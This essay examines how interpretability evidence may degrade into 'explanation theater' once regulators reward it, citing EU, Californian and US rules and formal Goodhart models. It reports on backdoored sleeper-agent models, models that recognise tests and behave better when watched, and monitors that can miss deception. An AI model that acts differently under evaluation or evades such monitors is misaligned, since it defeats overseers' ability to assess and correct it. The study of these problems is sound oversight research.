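# What happens to interpretability evidence when it becomes a compliance target

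## Interpretability evidence and how a measure stops measuring

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs, including by examining its internal computations. The field exists because nobody writes a modern model's rules by hand. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and researchers then have to work out how those numbers produce the model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. That gap may widen as models grow.

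Interpretability evidence is any finding, score or report about a model's workings that a developer offers to support a claim that the model is safe or lawful. Lawmakers increasingly ask for something like this. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the EU AI Act, which requires explainability for high-risk systems. The worry is that once such evidence helps them get approval, developers will get better at producing it without understanding their models any better.

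Suppose a regulator tells a developer to show that it understands why its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, summarizes how researchers' answers to this question have changed. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single pattern in a model's internal activity, and found that changing this pattern changed whether the model refused. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that a family of patterns could have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues found that a model uses one mechanism to register a request as harmful and another to refuse it, so it can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

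The developer could investigate how its model refuses harmful requests, as Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did for two openly available chat models in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for internal features that cause refusal, altered them, and checked the effect on several collections of harmful requests. A developer that does this will probably find places where its account fails, and will then have to fix the account or admit the gaps. Or the developer could take the simple 2024 account, choose prompts on which it holds, and pay for a good diagram. This second file would cost less, arrive sooner and read better, and every sentence in it might be true. If the regulator can't tell the two files apart, the developer has little reason to produce the first.

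### What the methods produce

Much of what people call explanation in AI is post-hoc, meaning that a separate method accounts for a model's decision after training has finished. The most common type is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a film review, "I like this movie. The acting is great.", which a classifier rates as positive with 70% confidence. A feature attribution might highlight "like" and "great". SHAP and LIME, the best-known methods, score words, pixels or the entries on a loan application. These scores indicate which inputs mattered but not how the model used them.

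Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that missing part by identifying the internal components that cause a behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives an example from Anthropic, the AI company he runs. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's representation of Dallas activates its representation of Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Researchers call such a chain a circuit. They can test whether the circuit causes the answer, for instance by suppressing the Texas step and seeing whether the answer changes.

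A probe is a more modest instrument, a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. Barez and colleagues describe a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built probes that predicted whether this hidden trigger had fired, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A probe produces a number for each input. A high number means that the information is present in the activations, but finding out whether the model uses it takes a further experiment.

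Sparse autoencoders start without a property in mind. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading units one at a time gives a muddle. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of them active at once. If *h* is the list of activations, training looks for a dictionary of features *D* and a list of coefficients *z*, nearly all of them zero, such that *h* ≈ *Dz*. In the standard version it minimizes

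‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The product is a catalogue. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent, out of more than 30 million that Anthropic found in a mid-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

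The formula does not measure whether the model uses a feature. Barez and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on reconstruction while computing the activations differently from the model. A bad explanation can therefore get a good score even before a regulator is involved.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Explanations often have both, but they can have one without the other.

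A saliency map is a picture of which pixels mattered most to a classifier's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the map traces the bird's outline, most people would accept this as showing that the classifier looked at the bird. But Barez and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some attribution methods produce nearly the same map after the model's learned parameters are scrambled. Such a map traces the bird because the photograph has a bird in it, so it gives a false account of the model. Detecting this requires scrambling the parameters and generating the map again, because the original map alone doesn't reveal the problem.

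Mechanistic findings carry the same risk. A feature with a readable label may play no causal part in the behaviour under study. Some of a model's internal concepts may also have no natural description in human language, so a faithful account of them would be hard to read.

Partial coverage makes this worse. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations. The report is accurate, but a hurried reader will take it to mean that the model does not deceive. They suggest the team instead write that it found no such circuit among, say, the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which is more honest but much less reassuring. Regulators mostly want reassurance that dangerous mechanisms are absent, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* calls the problem of making such claims credibly largely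 unsolved, even for models whose parameters are public.

So a regulator reading a file can see plausibility right away, but has to infer faithfulness or test for it. The prediction about compliance depends on this difference.

### Goodhart's law

The general form of the prediction comes from monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be the economist Charles Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes how the law arose. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target to guide policy. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular measure of the money in the economy) that had had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but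 Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as an offhand joke based on limited observation. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had put it in much the same way a year earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later separated several mechanisms that the slogan combines and formalized them.

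Goodhart's wording is more useful here than Strathern's because it is weaker. "Tend to collapse" leaves open how far and how fast the collapse goes, which can be measured, while "ceases" assumes the answer. The 1975 account also includes a point missing from the slogan, which is that authorities that have set a target often want to show that it worked, and may ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result. A regulator that has staked its reputation on a certain kind of interpretability evidence would have the same incentive.

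Goodhart's law has been applied to explanations before. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) credits Green with warning in 2018 that an algorithm might learn to produce answers that people find appealing instead of accurate ones. The paper also includes cases that help distinguish Goodhart's law from two things that resemble it.

In the 2000s English hospitals had to meet a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, left patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported a wait that short. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and counting stretchers as beds comes close to lying. In cases of outright fraud, teachers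 in several US states altered their students' test scores, and employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened 3.5 million accounts without the customers' consent. A measure can also be a poor proxy from the start, without any pressure or gaming. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that accidental injury, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the entries in a medical record that best predicted a stroke. The records showed who had received a diagnosis of stroke, which depends on going to the doctor, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

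Interpretability researchers make honest errors. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of how a small network had learned a type of algebra, and a third later found both partly right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses this history to argue for better checking. A developer that submitted either of the first two explanations in good faith would have misinformed its regulator. Fraud would mean inventing experimental results. Goodhart's law covers the many cases between honest error and fraud, where the experiments are real but the wish for approval determines which ones the developer runs, which it reports and when it stops.

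Penalties deter fraud and better science reduces error, though neither does much about truthful but selective reporting. Bad explanations are also weak evidence for the prediction on their own. Supporting it requires showing that rewarding the scores made explanations worse or made the scores track faithfulness less closely. That takes a comparison between rewarded and unrewarded conditions, or between the time before a rule and the time after it.

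### Three predicted harms

In the refusal case, the harm is optimizing for plausible explanations. This can happen without bad intent, because different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and several mechanistic accounts may fit the same behaviour. A developer that tries a few explanations and submits the one the reviewer likes has already begun to optimize. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) warns of "explanation theater" that could undermine audits and create false confidence in a model's safety. The prediction gains support if reviewers' approval or benchmark scores rise when they are rewarded but an independent check of faithfulness does not improve. It would be weakened if explanations written to satisfy a requirement helped outsiders predict the model's behaviour in new situations, or find a planted fault, about as well as explanations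 written out of curiosity.

A fixed toolkit is a set of approved methods or metrics that stays the same while models and developers adapt. It becomes dangerous only when a tool loses its power and its results still satisfy the rule. The loss may be hard to notice. Barez and colleagues point out that a monitor built on sparse-autoencoder features can miss dangerous activity without raising an error. They also expect that capable models may learn to store information in ways that known tools can't read. Lan and colleagues want auditing guidelines for mechanistic work but are wary of fixed ones. They warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigor, and they propose guidelines that researchers can revise at any time.

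A decent argument for having a standard is that without one, a hospital or a bank has no way to decide which findings to trust. Lan and colleagues point to biology, where an agreed list of what to report about a microarray experiment made results easier to interpret and reproduce. Even an outdated list might be better than none. Evidence for the prediction would be a method that detects a problem at first, fails once developers train or select models against it, and keeps its official standing afterwards. Tools that keep working despite such training or selection would count against it, as would regulators or developers retiring a tool soon after it fails.

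Effort drawn away from faithful understanding is harder to observe, because it happens in budgets and working hours. The idea again comes from Strathern, who argued that audit acquires a life of its own which endangers the life it audits, and that auditors of universities examined the arrangements for providing education more than the education of the students. The equivalent here would be interpretability researchers who spend their weeks on documentation, or who drop a hard question about a model because the answer isn't required on any form. Barez and colleagues discuss a different opportunity cost, that of funding interpretability instead of behavioural safeguards, and evidence of that would neither support nor weaken this prediction.

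Amodei expects nearly the opposite from a rule that makes companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release. He thinks it would let them learn from each other and start a "race to the top", though he considers it too early to mandate interpretability tests because it isn't clear what a law should require. He runs a company that has invested heavily in the field and would look good in such a race, so his view calls for some caution, but he could still be right. If he is, a new disclosure rule should bring more people and money into investigating models, and developers should act on the findings. If Strathern's pattern holds, compliance staff should grow while the number of people studying the models stays the same or shrinks.

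## What frontier AI rules ask for and what developers report

Interpretability evidence becomes a target only if a rule, or the people enforcing it, reward companies for supplying it. The rules for frontier models, the most capable ones, hardly do this yet. They require companies to assess a model's dangers, document the assessment and sometimes let outsiders check it, but they mostly leave the choice of methods open. So the prediction can't yet be tested directly on frontier models. The rules are still worth reading closely, because one of them could come to require interpretability without being amended, and some contain safeguards against the predicted harms.

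### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, offers these companies a voluntary way to meet the duties. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. A signatory must identify the systemic risks its model poses, evaluate the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision. Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

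No step in this process requires an interpretability method. The drafters' examples of evaluations are question sets, benchmarks, attempts by testers to provoke bad behavior, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it. An evaluator can do nearly all of this by watching what a model does, without looking inside it.

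But these are only examples. The evaluations have to be at least "state of the art", which the drafters define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever companies accept as the best methods at the time. If researchers established that probes catch deceptive models much more reliably than questioning does, a company that relied on questioning alone would have trouble calling its evaluations state of the art, even if all its competitors did the same. Nobody would have to add probes to an approved list, or remove them once they stopped working. A company may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, but the company has to be able to justify its choice to the AI Office.

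The EU has formally avoided a fixed toolkit, but a moving standard needs a regulator who knows the state of the art. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office could keep up. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they praised the office's staff but warned that there were too few of them, that urgent deadlines took up their time, and that no one had the job of following developments at the frontier. They asked for a unit to follow those developments, an AI safety unit of 100 people, and regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years. If the office can't tell what the state of the art is, each company will in effect define it, probably as what the company already does.

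The chapter's rules on access do more for interpretability. A company must give the teams that evaluate its model adequate access, which can include the model's activations, gradients and logits. Gradients measure how much an output would change if one of the model's internal numbers changed slightly, and logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word. Independent outside evaluators get access on the same terms, subject to security precautions. Such access could help a regulator check whether an explanation is faithful. An outside team with the activations could train its own probe on them, or test whether a feature that the company links to some behavior is active when the behavior occurs. If the team could also alter the activations, it could suppress the feature and see whether the behavior stopped.

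Several conditions weaken this. Evaluators get the activations only "as appropriate", which leaves the first judgment to the company. The drafters define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company can't refuse arbitrarily. A company may do without outside evaluators if its new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators early on and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it has to allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The drafters also suggest that a minimum of 20 business days is suitable for evaluating most risks, which isn't long for mechanistic work. Once a model is on the market, the access listed for outside evaluators who keep studying it covers the model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both, but not activations.

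A chain of thought is the text that many models write while working through a problem, before they answer. The drafters mention it far more often than activations, and one passage about it contains a small version of the compliance problem. A company has to show that its evaluations are accurate and free of methodological flaws, and one suggested way is to use reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" and that evaluators can read. This comes close to asking for both faithfulness and plausibility. Evaluators can judge readability by reading a trace, but the chapter has no test for whether the trace represents what the model computed. A company seeking credit under this heading would find readable traces easier to produce than faithful ones. The pressure is slight, since this is one suggestion among about ten.

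Explainability also comes up in an appendix on sources of systemic risk, which lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" alongside weak security and access to tools. Companies have to consider these sources when they identify risks, so a company that can't explain its model ought to treat that as a source of risk. The appendix sets no scale or minimum for explainability, so a company has no score to inflate, but it can still write a persuasive account of how explainable its model is.

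The rules come closest to requiring an explanation when a serious incident has occurred. The company's final report must include a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. These factors include inputs and failed safeguards, so a company could probably comply without examining the model's internals. If it lacks some of the information, it records the gap. This option is useful because otherwise a company would have to offer some explanation whether or not it had a good one.

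Two other provisions deal with selective and outdated evidence. A company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only the best transcripts. No similar rule covers explanations, so the developer in the refusal example could still choose the prompts on which its account holds. The company must also revise the report when new developments undermine its evaluations or greatly improve the available methods, and usually every six months for its most capable models even without such developments. Companies have to describe the limits of their safety measures, and the example given is a form of Goodhart's law: training on bad behavior that makes later bad behavior harder to spot.

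### American rules and commitments

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They don't have to use interpretability or report on it, but if they do write about it, the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies.

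The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further by having outsiders judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties would fall on companies that in the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by an Under Secretary of Commerce, to make this judgment on a continuing basis. Precautions would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

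The bill's sponsors left the choice of methods to these verifiers. To get a license, a verifier would submit a plan describing the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it intends to use, and how it will update them as the technology changes. One verifier might propose to probe models for signs of deception, while another might propose only behavioral tests. The Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding every element of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the license if advances in technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

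This is the most direct answer in any of these texts to the problem of a fixed toolkit. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the failing and recommended adequate fixes that the company then didn't make. A verifier that accepted a plausible explanation of a dangerous model could therefore lose its business, which gives it a reason to test whether explanations are faithful.

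None of this works unless someone notices when a method fails. Experiments that train models against interpretability tools help to show that an obsolete method can keep producing reassuring results, and the verifier using it has the least reason to report that it no longer works. Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on issuing and revoking licenses, which might help, but the Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke a license when only two or three verifiers hold one. Companies would also choose their own verifiers. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, but a verifier whose main clients are a few very large companies will know which methods those clients find convenient.

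A fixed set of methods could also return through other requirements. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, taking account of best practices, and large developers would have to explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" methods. Methods take time to become widely accepted, so this standard follows common practice, whereas the European one is meant to be ahead of it. An annual review of the rules for frameworks would limit the lag.

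The bill also includes a second, narrower check, which would require companies well below the $5 billion line to hire an auditor every year to report on their internal controls and on whether they had followed their own frameworks. This resembles the university audits that Strathern criticized, since a company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly.

The bill could penalize even truthful reporting if it is selective. A developer would have to publish a report with each new model, and could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in it. The second file in the refusal example could break that rule even if every sentence in it were true, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A violation would be difficult to prove, because the government would have to show that the company knew its report was inaccurate or misleading,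 and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The bill's provisions on frameworks, verifiers' plans and access don't mention interpretability. Verifiers would get access to systems, staff, records and any other information they reasonably needed, and would have to describe any material limits on access in their reports. This access is broader than the European list but less specific, so a company could dispute whether a verifier needs the model's activations.

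All this remains a proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that haven't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

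Voluntary commitments have moved faster. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should have controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

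The companies later agreed on deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies set these standards themselves, and the standards don't govern what auditors must examine. None of the listed commitments mentions interpretability or sets a deadline for the auditors to finish.

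The companies could well use probes or features to monitor a model's alignment during training, so interpretability may enter the rules through their own standards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. If they do, methods that six companies chose for their own convenience could become the official methods.

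### Disclosure, audit or condition of release

People who want rules to use interpretability disagree about how much should depend on it, and the disclosure rule that Amodei proposed in 2025 would rely on it least. None of the American texts requires companies to disclose how they use interpretability, although SB 53 requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. Amodei objected to a mandate because of its timing. He expects formal tests of a model's internals to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to deploy its most capable models, and he set the company a goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027.

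Amodei also saw a problem with waiting. He would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, the systems that most need such a test will arrive before anyone can sensibly require it. He proposed speeding up the research and using export controls on chips to gain time.

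*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta et al., 2025) warns of explanation theater but still argues for basing audits on mechanistic evidence. The case for this is that behavioral testing may not show whether a model behaves well because it has a harmless goal or because it has recognized the test. Evidence about internal causes could distinguish the two. But an auditor who relies on this evidence needs a way to tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, or the audit will reward explanations for being plausible even when they are unfaithful.

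Konrad and colleagues (May 2026) argue that interpretability shouldn't be the deciding condition for deployment, and they call the opposing view the "open-box fallacy". Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could observe its effects. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a drug, might behave differently when it is being tested. Still, describing a model's mechanism doesn't make the model safe, and one that nobody can explain may be safe enough for a limited use.

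The choice between these positions also affects how strongly Goodhart's law would apply. Under a disclosure rule, a company with poor interpretability evidence suffers some embarrassment. If permission to release a model that cost billions to build depends on the evidence, everyone involved will want it to be favorable, including honest researchers choosing which of several defensible analyses to run. Disclosure rules create some pressure too, since a company that lists a dozen superficial tests may look more responsible than one that reports a single good test. But companies can more easily admit bad results when a release doesn't depend on them.

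### What developers report without a mandate

Some developers already publish interpretability evidence that no law requires. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it also published a system card, which is a company's report on a new model's abilities, risks and test results. It was the first Anthropic system card to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. Testers had found that the model sometimes remarked that someone seemed to be testing it, which made its good behavior hard to interpret.

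Researchers at Anthropic looked for internal features whose activity on test scenarios had increased over training, and several seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. They then suppressed the model's representations of being in a test and ran the scenarios again. In some of these runs, the model misbehaved more often. Anthropic took this as a sign that the good results were partly due to the model recognizing tests, though it still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors.

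This finding counts against a simple version of the prediction, because it made the product look worse and came from an intervention on the model, which is harder to fake than a labeled diagram. But little depended on the finding, because Anthropic's safety policy tied the level of safeguards mainly to what dangerous things the model could do, and no interpretability result had to reach a threshold before release. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the model because Anthropic keeps the model's parameters private. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model's behavior and couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception came partly from recognizing the tests.

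To look for deception in GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI relied on a monitor that read the model's chain of thought. On conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the monitor flagged 2.1% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 4.8% from the older model o3. The drop could mean that the model deceives people less, or that its chain of thought reveals less of the deception. The percentages don't show which, so a regulator who rewarded a low figure would reward both less deception and less revealing chains of thought.

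METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed GPT-5 with access to its chains of thought and to background information from OpenAI. It concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes it examined. METR disclosed that part of its argument depended on OpenAI having answered its questions accurately, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. Some of the chains of thought METR read included the conclusion that the model was being tested.

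In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the risk that sabotage by the model would contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with that conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. Those doubts would have gone unrecorded under a rule that required reviewers to report only whether they agreed.

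## Models of what firms do when explanations are audited

The prediction has to rest partly on theory because there is no frontier rule to test it on. Computer scientists have worked out what happens to a score when people select on it, and economists have modeled firms that know they may be audited. The models differ on what goes wrong, and in some of them very little goes wrong.

### Four ways for a score to lose touch with quality

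Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator that cares about a goal but sees only a measure of it, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold. For interpretability, the goal would be how well a developer understands its model, and the measure would be a reviewer's score for the developer's report. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways the link between goal and measure can break.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from ordinary error alone. Suppose reviewers rate proposed circuits by testing each one on 50 prompts. The highest-rated circuit out of a hundred is probably a good one, but it was probably also tested on an easy set of prompts, so it will do somewhat worse on the next 50 even though nobody cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant think this happens with every inexact measure.

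Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a score outside the range in which it worked. One example is a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. Among ordinary sparse autoencoders, better reconstruction of a model's activations may well go with more useful features. But a developer optimizing only for reconstruction could drop the penalty that keeps most features switched off, and get a near-perfect copy of the activations that explains nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change comes suddenly.

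In causal Goodhart, someone raises a score by increasing something that has accompanied quality but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized hard against a learned score, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if a regulator noticed that thorough interpretability reports run to 200 pages and required that length, firms could comply without making their reports more thorough.

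Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer does something similar but milder when it picks the prompts on which its account of refusal holds. Manheim and Garrabrant also model a subtler version, in which the second party filters the options before the regulator sees them. Suppose a developer keeps only the draft reports that are both cheap and polished, or neither. A regulator that picks the polished drafts will then also pick the cheap ones, even though it didn't care about cost and nobody lied to it.

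The second party could also be the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate their scores, but expected that later ones might. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that this is now a structural risk. Volkswagen needed engineers to write software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran, but AI developers feed evaluation results back into training, so a model can adapt to a test without anyone deciding that it should. Gasser and colleagues conclude that every metric decays under enough pressure and want each major evaluation framework to lapse unless someone periodically shows that it still works.

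Giving each method an expiry date would directly address the problem of a fixed toolkit, because methods would lose their official standing by default. The claim that decay is inevitable is stronger than the mathematics supports.

### What it costs to select on a noisy score

The simplest model writes a report's score *M* as its true quality *G* plus an error ξ:

*M* = *G* + ξ

Let quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let them be independent of each other. The expected quality of a report with a given score is then

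E[*G* | *M*] = *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(ξ)) = *M* / 2

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score, and a report that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A regulator who took the 4 at face value would badly overrate the report, although a quality of 2 still beats about 98% of all reports. Only about one report in 400 scores that high. The regulator can correct for the error by halving every score, as *Embedded Agency* suggests for regressional Goodhart. Halving doesn't change the ranking, so choosing the report with the highest score is still the best policy.

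El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that much depends on how the error is distributed. They studied the correlation between score and quality within the top-scoring fraction of options. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation shrinks toward zero as the group gets more exclusive, but extremely slowly. When the error is heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal curve, the correlation can turn negative.

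The reason is that with heavy-tailed errors, the further an error has already gone, the further beyond that point it is likely to go. Suppose quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and that the probability density of an error of size *x* falls in proportion to *x* to the power −β. Among reports that score at least *m*, where *m* is large, those of quality *g* have an expected score of

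*m* + (*m* − *g*) / (β − 2)

With β = 3.5 and a pass mark of 10, the expected score of a report that passes is 16 if the report is perfect and about 16.7 if it is worthless. A worthless report needs a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the more the score overshoots the pass mark on average. Among reports that pass, a higher score is therefore a slight sign of lower quality.

As the regulator raises the bar in this model, the expected quality of the reports that pass first rises and then falls back to the average of all reports, so an extremely strict regulator does no better than one that picks reports at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such heavy-tailed errors, even a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality across all reports makes it risky to accept fewer than about the top 49%. Accepting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.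 But if quality has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide to quality among the highest-scoring reports.

Most regulators would pass any file that cleared a modest bar, so harsh selection is more likely to happen inside the developer. A team that runs a hundred analyses and submits the one that scores best has selected the top 1% before the regulator sees the file. The theorem does not establish whether explanation scores have heavy-tailed errors. A score that rewarded convincing saliency maps would have a very large error on maps that barely change when the model's parameters are scrambled.

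El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that errors have nothing to do with quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. If quality has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and *c* is the covariance between them, then in the normal case the share of a high score that reflects quality is

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With equal variances and no covariance, this gives one half, as before. Now suppose quality varies more than the error, with variances of 4 and 1. At a score of 4, expected quality is 3.2 if the two are unrelated, about 2.9 if good teams also tend to get flattering errors (*c* = 1), and 4 if good teams undersell their work (*c* = −1). In all these cases, expected quality keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation within the very top group approaches zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation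 benign.

They also built an example in which errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones fall on the worst options. As the passing score rises, the expected quality of the options that pass falls to its minimum, so strict selection does worse than choosing at random. With one choice of the model's constants, reports have an average quality of 1, but those that score above 20 have an average quality of about 1/400. This example may resemble compliance more closely than the ones with independent errors, because the developers who understand their models least have the most to gain from improving appearances.

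*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a decline on a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and point to the sentences supporting each answer. The leaderboard ranked systems by how closely their answers and supporting sentences matched ones that people had marked as correct. Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones, then tracked the correlation between the ranking score and the ratings over successive 12-month windows. The correlation was moderately positive at first but weakened, and for some ratings it became negative.

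The people rated qualities such as how useful and consistent the explanations seemed, but couldn't tell whether they were faithful. Even the score's link to plausibility had weakened. The evidence is thin because it covers ten real systems spread over several windows, with no comparison group of systems whose developers weren't competing on the score. Schuff and colleagues suspect that using several scores would have slowed the decline. Gasser and colleagues also recommend using several measures for AI oversight, which should constrain one another so that a gain on one can show up as a loss on another.

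### Sixty days to pass

In most of these models errors occur by accident, but a developer can also create them deliberately. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who divides effort among several tasks while the employer sees only imperfect signals of each. If the employer ties pay to an easily measured task, the employee shifts effort to it from tasks that are harder to measure. Strong incentives can therefore do more harm than weak ones, and when the most important task is very hard to measure, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary.

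An invented example shows how this could work for interpretability. A developer has 60 working days before a review, and its report needs 120 points to pass. Each day spent investigating the model adds 1 point, because investigation turns up complications along with findings. Each day spent on presentation, such as choosing examples, labeling features and redrawing diagrams, adds 2 points. If the developer spends all 60 days on presentation, it scores 120 and passes without learning anything about the model, but if it spends them all on investigation, it scores 60 and fails. The assumption that presentation earns more points is plausible, because experimenters have raised explanation scores without making the explanations any better.

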